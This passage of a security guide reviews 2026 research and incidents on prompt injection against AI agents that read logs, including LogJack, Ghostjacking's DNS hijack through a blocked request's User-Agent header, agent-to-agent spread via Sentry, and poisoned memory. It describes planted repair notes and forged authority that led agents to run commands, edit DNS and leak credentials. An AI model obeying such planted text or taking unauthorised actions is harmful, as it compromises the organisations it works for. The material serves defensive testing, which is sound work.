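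Adding defences did not always reduce errors. Against forged authority, the rate of wrong labels was 22% with filtering and 15% with the structured prompt alone, though this gap is within the study's margin of error of about 7 to 9 points. Constrained output raised the rate to 33%, a larger difference than that margin. Without the filter, the false claim reaches the model intact, and restricting the form of the answer cannot undo the claim's effect on the judgement. This explains why the restriction didn't help, but not why it did worse than the structured prompt alone. The researchers suggest that a forced choice between two labels tips more decisions towards benign, but they did not test this, and their description of the method lists three labels, including "suspicious".

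Fake structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, but the researchers counted no explicit benign label among them. The summaries instead omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. According to the paper, a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. However, the one example the paper prints says that the entry "has been classified as benign", so the distinction between a corrupted summary and an explicit benign label may be less clear than the figures suggest.

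Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structured prompts, 13.2% with filtering and 11.8% with constrained output. All four averages are lowered by the obfuscated text, which never worked. For forged authority and fake structure alone, the average fell from about 51% without defences to 23% with filtering and 24% with constrained output. Constrained output has a lower overall average than filtering because it did better against direct overrides. The study did not test the two defences together.

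All 48 conditions altered the malicious entries, so there is no baseline for how often the model errs without planted text. The obfuscated text is a rough substitute. It never produced a failure, so ordinary mistakes probably explain few of the failures in the other conditions.

The study's main limits are that it tested only one small, old model and used artificial logs. Its attacker also never saw the model's answers and could not try again. The study also shows how quickly such results can date. The researchers built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that direct overrides would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but none fooled the real model.

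### What newer tests found

Success rates for planted text vary widely across other tests from 2026. Karanjai and colleagues built a set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile, and tested three production models on it. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Layered defences reduced the success rate to 8.4%. These figures combine attacks with four aims, including causing false alarms and stealing information, so the study does not directly replicate *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

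Canale tests newer models in a setting closer to a working SOC. In a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 decided whether alerts deserved an analyst's attention. The prompt told them to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed, instruction-like strings barely worked. Even with such text in every writable field of an attack's records, flash-lite closed one case because of it and Gemini 4 closed none. The text also led flash-lite to keep open three cases that it would otherwise have closed.

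An attacker who adapted did better. Another model played the attacker, writing text for the fields an intruder would control, seeing only the verdict, and trying again. Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text. Of the remaining 27, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 without planted text, and the attacker got 17% of the other 24 closed at the first attempt, with no further success in four. The successful text gave plausible cover stories, such as an approved emergency repair or a routine health check, rather than orders.

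This agrees with the earlier finding that false authority works better than direct commands, and with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about false context. But the 17% is only four of 24 cases, and a real attacker rarely learns a SOC's verdict so directly. Canale also worked alone, with simulated logs and a small attacking model. When Canale placed Gemini 4 in a full detection system, the adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because every attack had also raised an alert that the attacker's text could not affect.

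Planted log text has also worked against a commercial product. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how text in a User-Agent header reached Google's cloud assistant when a customer asked about recent logs. The assistant could then show the customer a phishing link, while the planted text stayed hidden unless the customer opened the full log entry. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and in March 2025 Google announced a fix that stopped the assistant from turning addresses in its log summaries into clickable links. The fix doesn't stop the model from following instructions planted in a log.

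### A corrupted judgement and an unauthorised action

Most of these experiments measured what a model concluded or wrote. In the SpiderLabs demonstration, for example, researchers placed a request to report a different source address in a User-Agent header, a URL and an attempted username. The models' summaries gave the false address. LevelBlue withheld the models' names and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work.

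The log still held the correct address. A person who checked it would find the error, but an agent that relied on its own summary might instruct the firewall to block the wrong machine. Software can also act on the model's conclusion without another decision by the model. In Canale's basic set-up, a "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert automatically.

These results therefore apply best to the example company's tool for closing alerts, because a wrong label and a wrong closure are almost the same event. They apply less well to the allow-list. A vague summary can be enough to help an attacker, but a useful allow-list entry must contain the right address, in a valid tool call that the harness accepts. Success rates for labels and summaries could therefore overstate the chance of an unauthorised change. They could also understate the harm, because a tool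 call can take effect without an analyst being misled first. *Poisoning the Watchtower* predicts that agents with tools are more exposed but does not test any, whereas *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measures whether agents ran planted commands.

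## Test whether planted instructions make the agent act

To find out whether planted text can make an agent change a firewall, a tester has to give the agent its tools, let it read hostile data and record the actions it attempts, without letting them take effect. Shah's LogJack, from April 2026, does this with agents that read error logs and run commands to repair cloud systems. These are not SOC agents, but they also read text that outsiders can influence and have permission to change settings.

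### Record the commands without running them

Shah placed the test logs in a real Amazon cloud account and gave each model five tools. Three read the prepared material, and the harness blocked attempts to read anything else. The other two accepted any command for the cloud account or the computer's command line, but the harness recorded and classified these commands without running them, so a destructive command could do no damage.

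LogJack has 42 texts. Thirty-two contain a planted command, such as one that would give an account more permissions, copy data out or change a configuration. In six of them, the command would run the attacker's own code. The other ten texts are controls, with realistic errors and no attack. Some controls are reports on resolved incidents that include the repairs, to test whether a model repeats old commands simply because it reads them.

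Shah tested eight models under three system prompts, running every text five times for each combination of model and prompt. The repetition matters because the models' output is partly random. Each combination had 160 attack trials (32 texts × 5 runs) and 50 control trials.

A trial could last up to eight turns, but the harness stopped it at the first dangerous command because the model's later actions would have depended on the harness's reply as well as on the log. To see what the agent does next, a defender can build a simulated allow-list that accepts the new entry and returns the usual success message. The defender can then check whether the agent also closes the alert that would have revealed the change. In either design, the agent should use a test account with no rights in the live network, so that a bug in the interception code can't open a real firewall.

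### Decide what counts as a success

Shah's hijack rate is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command the agent runs is the planted one, word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the agent runs any dangerous command, so it includes the hijacks. The harness identifies dangerous commands by matching patterns, a method Shah calls brittle. These are the results under the "active" prompt, which told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.

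| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

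The ranking of models depends on the measure used. Kimi K2.5's hijack rate of 11.9% is only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but Kimi ran some dangerous command in 42.5% of attack trials and in none of the control trials. The hostile logs therefore affected it far more than its hijack rate alone indicates.

The hijack rate misses any planted command that the model alters before running it. It also misses cases where the model runs a dangerous command of its own first, because the harness then ends the trial. Shah says this early stop makes the influence rate a lower bound, but the stop can only lower the hijack rate, because a trial that ends this way has already counted towards the influence rate.

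Neither measure quite suits the example company. Its attacker wants 203.0.113.7 on the allow-list and doesn't care how the agent words the tool call. An agent that allows the whole range 203.0.113.0/24 has given the attacker more than the planted text requested, yet a word-for-word comparison would record no hijack. The company should instead check its simulated systems after each trial to see whether the allow-list now lets 203.0.113.7 through, whether the alert is closed, and whether the address can reach a server that it couldn't reach before.

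### Compare with logs that contain no attack

An agent may run risky commands even when the log contains no attack. The control trials show how much of the influence rate comes from this ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials. Shah interprets this to mean that the hostile text led Sonnet to investigate and repair things in risky ways of its own.

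Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 25 of 160 attack trials (15.6%) and 9 of 50 control trials (18%), so its influence rate alone shows no effect of the attack. The hijack rate does show an effect, because 14 of the 25 commands matched the planted text exactly, and a model is very unlikely to write an attacker's exact command by chance.

Llama's 44% on the controls is a problem even without an attacker. It also makes the controls harder to compare with the attacks, since the texts differ and may lead a model to act more or less often for other reasons. Matched pairs would give a cleaner comparison. The example company could run one alert about a blocked request twice, changing only the User-Agent header. If the agent closes both versions, the planted text was not the cause.

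Testers may also want to record whether the model notices the attack, but this is a poor substitute for recording what it does. Sonnet flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 attack trials and Opus in 128. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. These totals don't prove that, because Sonnet's 115 flagged trials and 31 dangerous ones add up to 146, fewer than the 160 it ran, so the two groups may not overlap. A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. The model identified a text as suspicious and removed the address that would have received stolen data, but still ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting on a live system.

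### Why a routine repair note works better than an obvious attack

Shah wrote some of the planted texts as open attempts to override the model, and others as ordinary repair notes that cite an invented company procedure. GPT-4o resisted one of the open attempts in all five trials and followed one of the repair notes in all five. Shah reports the same pattern in other models, but gives examples rather than a rate for each kind of text.

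*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on diagnosing network problems, with instructions planted in tickets, alerts and logs. Without any defence, blunt instructions led to an unsafe tool call in 67.5% of cases, and plausible ones, such as a false approval or an invented emergency, in 97.5%. This fits the results for forged authority in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

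A likely reason is that the repair note describes the kind of work the agent is supposed to do. A debugging agent searches logs for the cause of a fault and a way to fix it, and the planted text supplies both. Devstral 2 ran one planted command in all five trials and justified it with the line "The resolution is documented in the logs". The note also contains little that a model trained to refuse crude attacks could recognise.

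A test that consists mostly of crude override attempts will therefore make an agent look safer than it is. For the example company, planted texts would be more informative if they resembled what its analysts write every day, such as a note that an address belongs to an approved scanner or that a colleague has already dealt with the alert.

### How the system prompt changes the result

Shah's "passive" prompt added an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes. With this prompt, Llama's hijack rate fell from 86.2% to 30.0%. The rate fell to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.6% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next, and zero for the other four models. No model ran a dangerous command on the controls under this prompt.

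That is a large effect for one sentence. But an agent told not to execute anything has no need for write tools, and a company that only wants a report can get a firmer guarantee by removing them. The instruction is not a substitute for removing the tools, since Llama still ran the planted command in nearly a third of trials after being told not to execute anything.

A third prompt urged models to execute any fix they found. On the six texts that tried to run the attacker's code, GPT-4o complied in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the active prompt, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Warnings about untrusted text also vary in effect. When Shayoni and colleagues added one to the prompt, unsafe actions under attack fell to 3.75% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 63.75% for Qwen2.5 7B. The test should therefore use the exact prompt that the agent will have when deployed.

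### How much a zero proves

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hijacks in 160 trials, but its true rate could still be above zero. The usual method is to find the highest rate $p$ that could plausibly have produced this result. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so

$$(1-p)^{160} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.023$$

A result of no hijacks in 160 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, because at that rate a tester would still see none about one time in 40. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,700 trials with no hijacks.

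This calculation treats every trial as independent, and LogJack's were not. Each text appears five times, and several models gave the same response to a text all five times. If that always happened, the 160 trials would contain only 32 separate pieces of evidence. A standard correction for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials, $m$ is the number of repeats per text, and $\rho$ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical). With $\rho = 0.5$, the 160 trials are worth about 53, and the upper limit rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth 32 and the limit is 10.9%. A run of zeros gives no way to estimate $\rho$, so Sonnet's limit could lie anywhere in that range.

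The same problem weakens the comparison between attack trials and controls. Sonnet's 31 dangerous trials could have come from as few as seven texts. If seven of the 42 texts provoked risky commands for reasons unrelated to the attacks, there would still be a 12% chance that all seven fell among the 32 attack texts. It is more likely that the planted text influenced Sonnet, but the test doesn't rule out chance.

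Writing more texts is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones. Suppose the example company can run 75 trials and sees no unauthorised change. If repeats of a text always give the same result, the true rate of unauthorised changes could be as high as 22% with 15 texts run five times each, compared with 4.8% with 75 different texts run once each. A few repeats are still worthwhile because they show how consistent the agent is.

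### What happens over many attempts

An outsider can send a website hundreds of requests at almost no cost, so a low success rate per attempt may not protect the agent for long. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and all are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 1% per attempt, 200 attempts succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$.

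Published tests show how far real results depart from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 screen-control scenarios. All of these results except The Decoder's are for tests without additional safeguards. The table compares them all with what the formula predicts from the average success rate per attempt.

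| Model and setting | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

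The formula's result is too high every time because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once the attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts on the hard ones add little. In the Opus 5 screen-control test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

This is reassuring only for a company whose agent resembles one of the scenarios that were hard to attack. A company runs one agent with one prompt and one set of tools, and if that agent is an easy target, the average across other scenarios will understate its risk.

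Independence can fail for other reasons too. An attacker may learn from each failure, which raises the chance of eventual success. The SIEM may also group 200 requests from one address into a single alert. The agent would then read many planted texts together, and the outcome would be closer to one trial than to 200. The company can test this by giving the agent such an alert.

### Let the tester adapt to the defence

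All of Shah's texts were fixed before the test began, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after a failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The published success rates for attacks on most of these defences were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

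In an adaptive test, the tester tries several texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. "Prompt sandwiching", the repeated-instruction defence that also did little in *Log-To-Leak*, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones. In one subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

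The researchers conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it sound. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gives a recent example. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against a setting that automatically checks the agent's actions, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

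Zero successes in 720 trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.5% if the trials are independent, or up to 5% if the ten repeats of each scenario always agree. Rehberger's result is far above both limits, but it doesn't contradict the first test, because a confidence interval applies only to attacks like those in the sample and Rehberger's was of a different kind.

Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk to a particular deployment. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence scores. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and that they risk detection with each attempt. Both points apply to a SOC, although an attacker could practise on their own copy of a commercial product. A reasonable compromise is to tell the testers which model and defences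 the company uses, let them see the agent's tool calls, and count how many attempts they need to succeed.

The researchers also found that hostile text can fool models used to judge the results, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. A test that inspects the simulated allow-list avoids this problem, because an ordinary program can check whether the address is there.

### What current models score

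Newer models resist planted text better than those in LogJack. The most comparable publicly available figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark uses attacks that people found in public competitions, and measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

Anthropic's July results use 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, uses 1,810. Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

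| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one set of results and 27.0% in another, so small differences between sources mean little. A change of source can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2.3% and 94.3%. The two worst scores in the table belong to open models, so a company that hosts an open model to keep its logs private may be choosing one that outsiders can manipulate far more easily.

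Gray Swan works with several of the developers whose models it ranks, though it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its attacks are a fixed collection, so a low score doesn't show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. Opus 5 let through 2.0% within 15 attempts, but in Anthropic's adaptive test, where the attacker had 200 attempts, it failed in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. Adding a detector that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced that to four.

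Results from developers' own tests call for even more caution. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal evaluation. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with its methods. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built GPT-Red partly because its newest models had reached the top of the commonly used tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office workflows from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

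Results also don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when reading cloud logs, the same model ran Shah's planted commands in 8.8% of trials. A buyer who relied on the coding result would have missed this weakness.

### Whether any test covers firewalls and allow-lists

*NetInjectBench* comes closest, with scenarios that include firewall logs, changes to network access lists and the improper dismissal of security alerts. But the agent makes every change through one general configuration tool, chooses only one tool call per scenario, and runs on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *LogJack* treats changes to cloud security groups as dangerous, but Shah doesn't report how often models made them.

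In the "security weakening" category of OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 8.1% and GPT-6 Astra 0.0% without an added policy on when to ask for approval. These tests use ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to see whether the agent causes harm by accident. They measure overreach, so a model that does well on them may still obey a planted instruction.

None of these tests gives a current leading model separate tools for closing alerts, editing an allow-list and changing firewall rules, then measures how often attacks trigger each one. The example company has to measure this itself. It could start with matched alerts for each field an attacker can write to, using a plausible note about 203.0.113.7 as the planted text, and report a separate attack success rate for each tool. If even one attack gets the model to edit the allow-list, the company can't rely on the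 model to refuse planted instructions.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the reasoning setting. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason before acting lowered the attacker's success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

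## Follow the damage from one agent to other systems

Suppose a planted note gets past the example company's tests and the company's agent adds 203.0.113.7 to the allow-list. The attacker still has to turn that entry into access to other machines, which MITRE ATLAS lists as lateral movement. The entry may open a network path, or the agent's tools may expose passwords and keys. Another agent may act on what this one writes, and the attacker's text may stay in the agent's memory or settings after the session ends. Each of these routes depends on a condition that the company can check, and often remove, before an attack.

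### What 203.0.113.7 can reach

The new entry lets the attacker's requests to the company's website skip inspection, but it gives the attacker no other access. This helps only if the website has a flaw that the firewall kept attackers from exploiting, such as a search form open to SQL injection. Otherwise, the attacker gets the same pages as any other visitor.

A flaw that lets the attacker run commands on the web server is much more serious, because the attacker can then try every system the server can contact. These usually include the customer database, whose password is often in a file on the server. The table compares this flaw with the firewall rule from the earlier ranking, which opened 40 internal servers to the same address.

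| Target | After the allow-list entry | After the firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Hostile requests arrive without inspection | Inspection continues as before |
| Website's login page | A password is still necessary, but the filter no longer stops mass guessing | No change |
| The 40 internal servers | Out of reach, unless the attacker takes over the web server and it can contact them | Reachable directly, though each may still require a login |
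| Customer database | Reachable only through the web server | Reachable directly if it runs on one of the 40, with a password |
| The agent's service account | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless one of the 40 stores its credentials |

The chance that an attacker gets from the allow-list to a second system is a product:

$$P = p_{\text{agent}} \times p_{\text{flaw}} \times p_{\text{next}}$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the chance that the agent adds the entry, $p_{\text{flaw}}$ is the chance that the attacker then finds a usable flaw in the website, and $p_{\text{next}}$ is the chance that the web server then leads to another system. With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, $P$ is 3%. An attacker who can try the agent without limit may push $p_{\text{agent}}$ close to 1, but $P$ then rises only to about 10%, because planting more notes does not create flaws in the website. If the company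 stops the web server from contacting any other system, $P$ falls to zero whatever the value of $p_{\text{agent}}$. But a real website needs its database, so the company can usually only reduce $p_{\text{next}}$, for example by giving the server a database account that can read only a few tables.

The entry may also make the agent harder for the attacker to reach. If the firewall no longer inspects requests from 203.0.113.7, it may stop raising alerts about them, and the agent would then receive no more text from that address. An attacker who also wants the agent to close an alert would have to send the instruction from another address.

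Attackers who do get in can move quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. An allow-list entry that lasts 24 hours gives an attacker about 50 times that average. Breakout time excludes the time needed to find a flaw in the website, but an attacker who already knows of one could reach another system long before a daily review of the allow-list.

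### Ghostjacking: a blocked request that led to a DNS change

The closest public case to a coerced network change is Ghostjacking, which the Israeli startup Tenet Security presented at DEF CON 34 in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describe the attack on Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers web traffic.

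1. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web application firewall blocks. Its User-Agent header contains text that imitates a security scanner's report of a DNS problem.
2. Cloudflare logs the blocked request, including the header.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked events. The agent reads the header and treats the supposed problem as something to repair.
4. The agent uses a Cloudflare tool with write access to change the address behind the company's domain name and to add an alias record.
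5. The agent reports the issue as resolved.

The new records allow the attacker to reroute the company's web traffic and email. According to Tenet's summary, quoted by SecurityWeek, the domain was taken over even though every request had already been blocked.

SC Media describes a demonstration using the code editor Cursor as the agent, with one connection for reading Cloudflare's logs and another for making changes. Tenet's success rate of 9 times out of 10 is for a different agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall*, adds that these tests used the set-up Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet ran ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

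Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack. The two results are compatible because Shah's texts were fixed, while Tenet could adjust its wording until it worked. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet had one AI session write attacks for another, and that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. It is unclear whether Tenet wrote the Cloudflare text this way.

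The DNS change gives the attacker traffic meant for the company, but not access to its internal network. That traffic may include passwords that customers and employees type into a copy of the login page, or emails with password reset links. The attacker can use these passwords and links to take over valid accounts on other systems. Someone has to send the attacker something useful before the company repairs the record, so a busy domain is worth more than a disused one.

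The attack works only if one agent can both read outsiders' text and edit DNS without approval. A company can stop it by giving the agent that reviews logs no write access, or by requiring a person to approve each DNS change. Tenet's first recommendation, to deny agents outbound network access by default, would probably not be enough to prevent this attack. It stops an agent from downloading an attacker's code, but this agent makes the change through Cloudflare's interface, which it has to reach to do its job.

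The analyst's request, to look through blocked web requests and deal with any problems, is very close to what the example company's agent routinely does, although Cursor and Claude Code are programming assistants rather than SOC products, and DNS is not a firewall.

### Credentials that the agent's tools can reach

An agent that can read a password or key for another system can give an attacker access to that system without changing any setting. Tenet showed this with Datadog, which companies use to monitor their software. Many websites include a Datadog key in their public pages so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. Anyone who copies one can submit a false error report that suggests a repair.

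When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it followed a repair suggested in a planted report and ran a malicious package, which sent cloud credentials to the attacker. The attacker could then use the credentials from their own computer without the agent, and deleting the planted report would not stop them.

IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the research firm, who advises companies to treat such monitoring systems "as open to anyone". He lists similar inputs, including fraud alerts, abuse mailboxes and vendor bulletins.

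This route works only if a program that the agent starts can both read a credential and send it out. Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, blocks credential reads and denies outbound connections by default. A thief can also do less with credentials that expire within minutes or work only from the company's own network.

The example company's agent is less exposed than a programmer's assistant because none of its six tools runs arbitrary commands. Its harness can hold the service account's key outside the model's context, so planted text cannot make the model reveal it. Adding a general command-line tool to help with investigations would remove this protection.

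Permissions for outbound connections also have to be narrow. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes how Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tested a company's internal assistant for managing code. The testers got the assistant to treat their requests as part of an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for an outside repository on GitHub, a service for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code to the testers' account.

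In this case the attackers supplied the credential instead of stealing one. The company's rule approved all of GitHub, where anyone can open an account, although the assistant probably needed only the company's own part of it. A rule for a security agent can fail in the same way if it approves an entire cloud provider because the company's logs are stored there.

### When one agent trusts another's conclusion

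Tenet's attack on Sentry, a service that collects software errors, involved two agents from different companies. Sentry's AI agent, Seer, analyses error reports. An attacker submits a false report with a suggested fix, using an identifier that websites publish by design. When the coding agent Cursor queries Sentry about the error, Seer reads the report and returns the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepts the finding and runs the attacker's package.

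SC Media reports that the researchers call this "agent-to-agent lateral movement". Seer only had to repeat the attacker's text in a form that a more powerful agent would accept, and did not need permission to run anything on the programmer's computer. Taking write tools away from an agent is therefore not always enough, because another agent may act on the first agent's output.

The example company would face this problem if it bought a second agent to carry out responses. Suppose its present agent loses all its write tools but can still comment on alerts. An attacker gets the first agent to comment that 203.0.113.7 is an approved scanner, and the response agent reads the comment and updates the allow-list. A record of where the claim came from would help here too, but it would have to be passed intact from the first product to the second.

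Researchers had shown before Ghostjacking that an attack on one AI agent could spread to others. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024 that spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that read a hostile email copied its instructions into the messages it sent, where other people's assistants read them, so one successful injection could affect many victims. In a security team, a shared case-management system could spread instructions the same way if several agents read and write the same cases.

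For damage to spread from one agent to another, the receiving agent must treat the other agent's output as more reliable than the data behind it, and must have the power to act on that output. A company can reduce this trust by having agents exchange fixed fields, such as an address and a label, instead of free text. This stops a planted command from passing through, but not a false verdict. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, forged authority could still change a label when the model had only a few to choose from. For changes such as allow-list entries, ordinary software should therefore check the claim against the company's own records, whichever agent makes it.

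### Memory and settings that outlast the session

If the harness starts each alert with a fresh context, a planted instruction normally disappears when the agent finishes, but it survives if the agent or another program stores it somewhere that a later session reads. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways. Text in a ticket, email or document affects the agent again only if a search retrieves it. Text in the agent's long-term memory is more dangerous, because the harness adds it to every later session, whatever the subject.

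The stored feedback that Microsoft's phishing agent uses could serve as such a memory. If an attacker got one false sentence into it, the agent might dismiss their emails for months.

Memory can also give an attacker continuing control. Brodt and colleagues include a demonstration from October 2024 in which a stored instruction made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new orders from a page the attacker could edit, so the attacker could change the agent's task without planting anything new. This requires persistent memory and an agent that reads web pages. Of the 36 cases in the paper, only this one and an attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 gave the attacker this kind of control through prompts alone. Other attackers who could run code through an agent installed ordinary remote-control software.

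Coker reports that a Ghostjacking attacker could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration and tools. A configuration change can be worse than a false memory, because if the agent can edit the file that lists which commands need approval, one coerced edit may remove the approval step from every later session. The attacker may also be able to supply a malicious tool instead of planting text. CrowdStrike describes a real case from 2025 in which criminals published a copy of an MCP server for the email service Postmark. The copy forwarded users' emails to an address the criminals controlled.

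All of these work only if an attacker can change something that future sessions trust. To prevent this, a company can store the agent's configuration and tool list where the agent's account has no write access, and have a person confirm each addition to its memory. Brodt and colleagues note that the person can still make mistakes. They also discuss resetting the agent regularly, which limits how long a planted memory lasts but does not prevent the first injection, and deletes anything useful the agent had learned. The example company's agent has no long-term memory, but it reads old notes on alerts, so those notes need an expiry date or a label showing who wrote them.

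### How many companies Ghostjacking could affect

Coker's article begins with the claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. This seems to be based on how many of them use the affected services. According to the article, 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a Cloudflare customer is exposed to the DNS attack only if it has also connected an agent that can read the logs and edit the DNS records, and the percentages don't show how many customers have done this.

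Tenet's more direct count is far lower. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, and confirmed that six of them are Fortune 500 companies, or 1.2% of the list. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders cannot see how most companies configure their agents, but these findings do not support a figure close to half.

Tenet also did not show that it could change the DNS records of any of those 48. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. The evidence is stronger for the method Tenet used against Sentry. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes an earlier version of the attack from June 2026, in which AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's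 test code. Agents at real companies have therefore followed instructions in an outsider's error report, but the code they ran was harmless and did not change any network.

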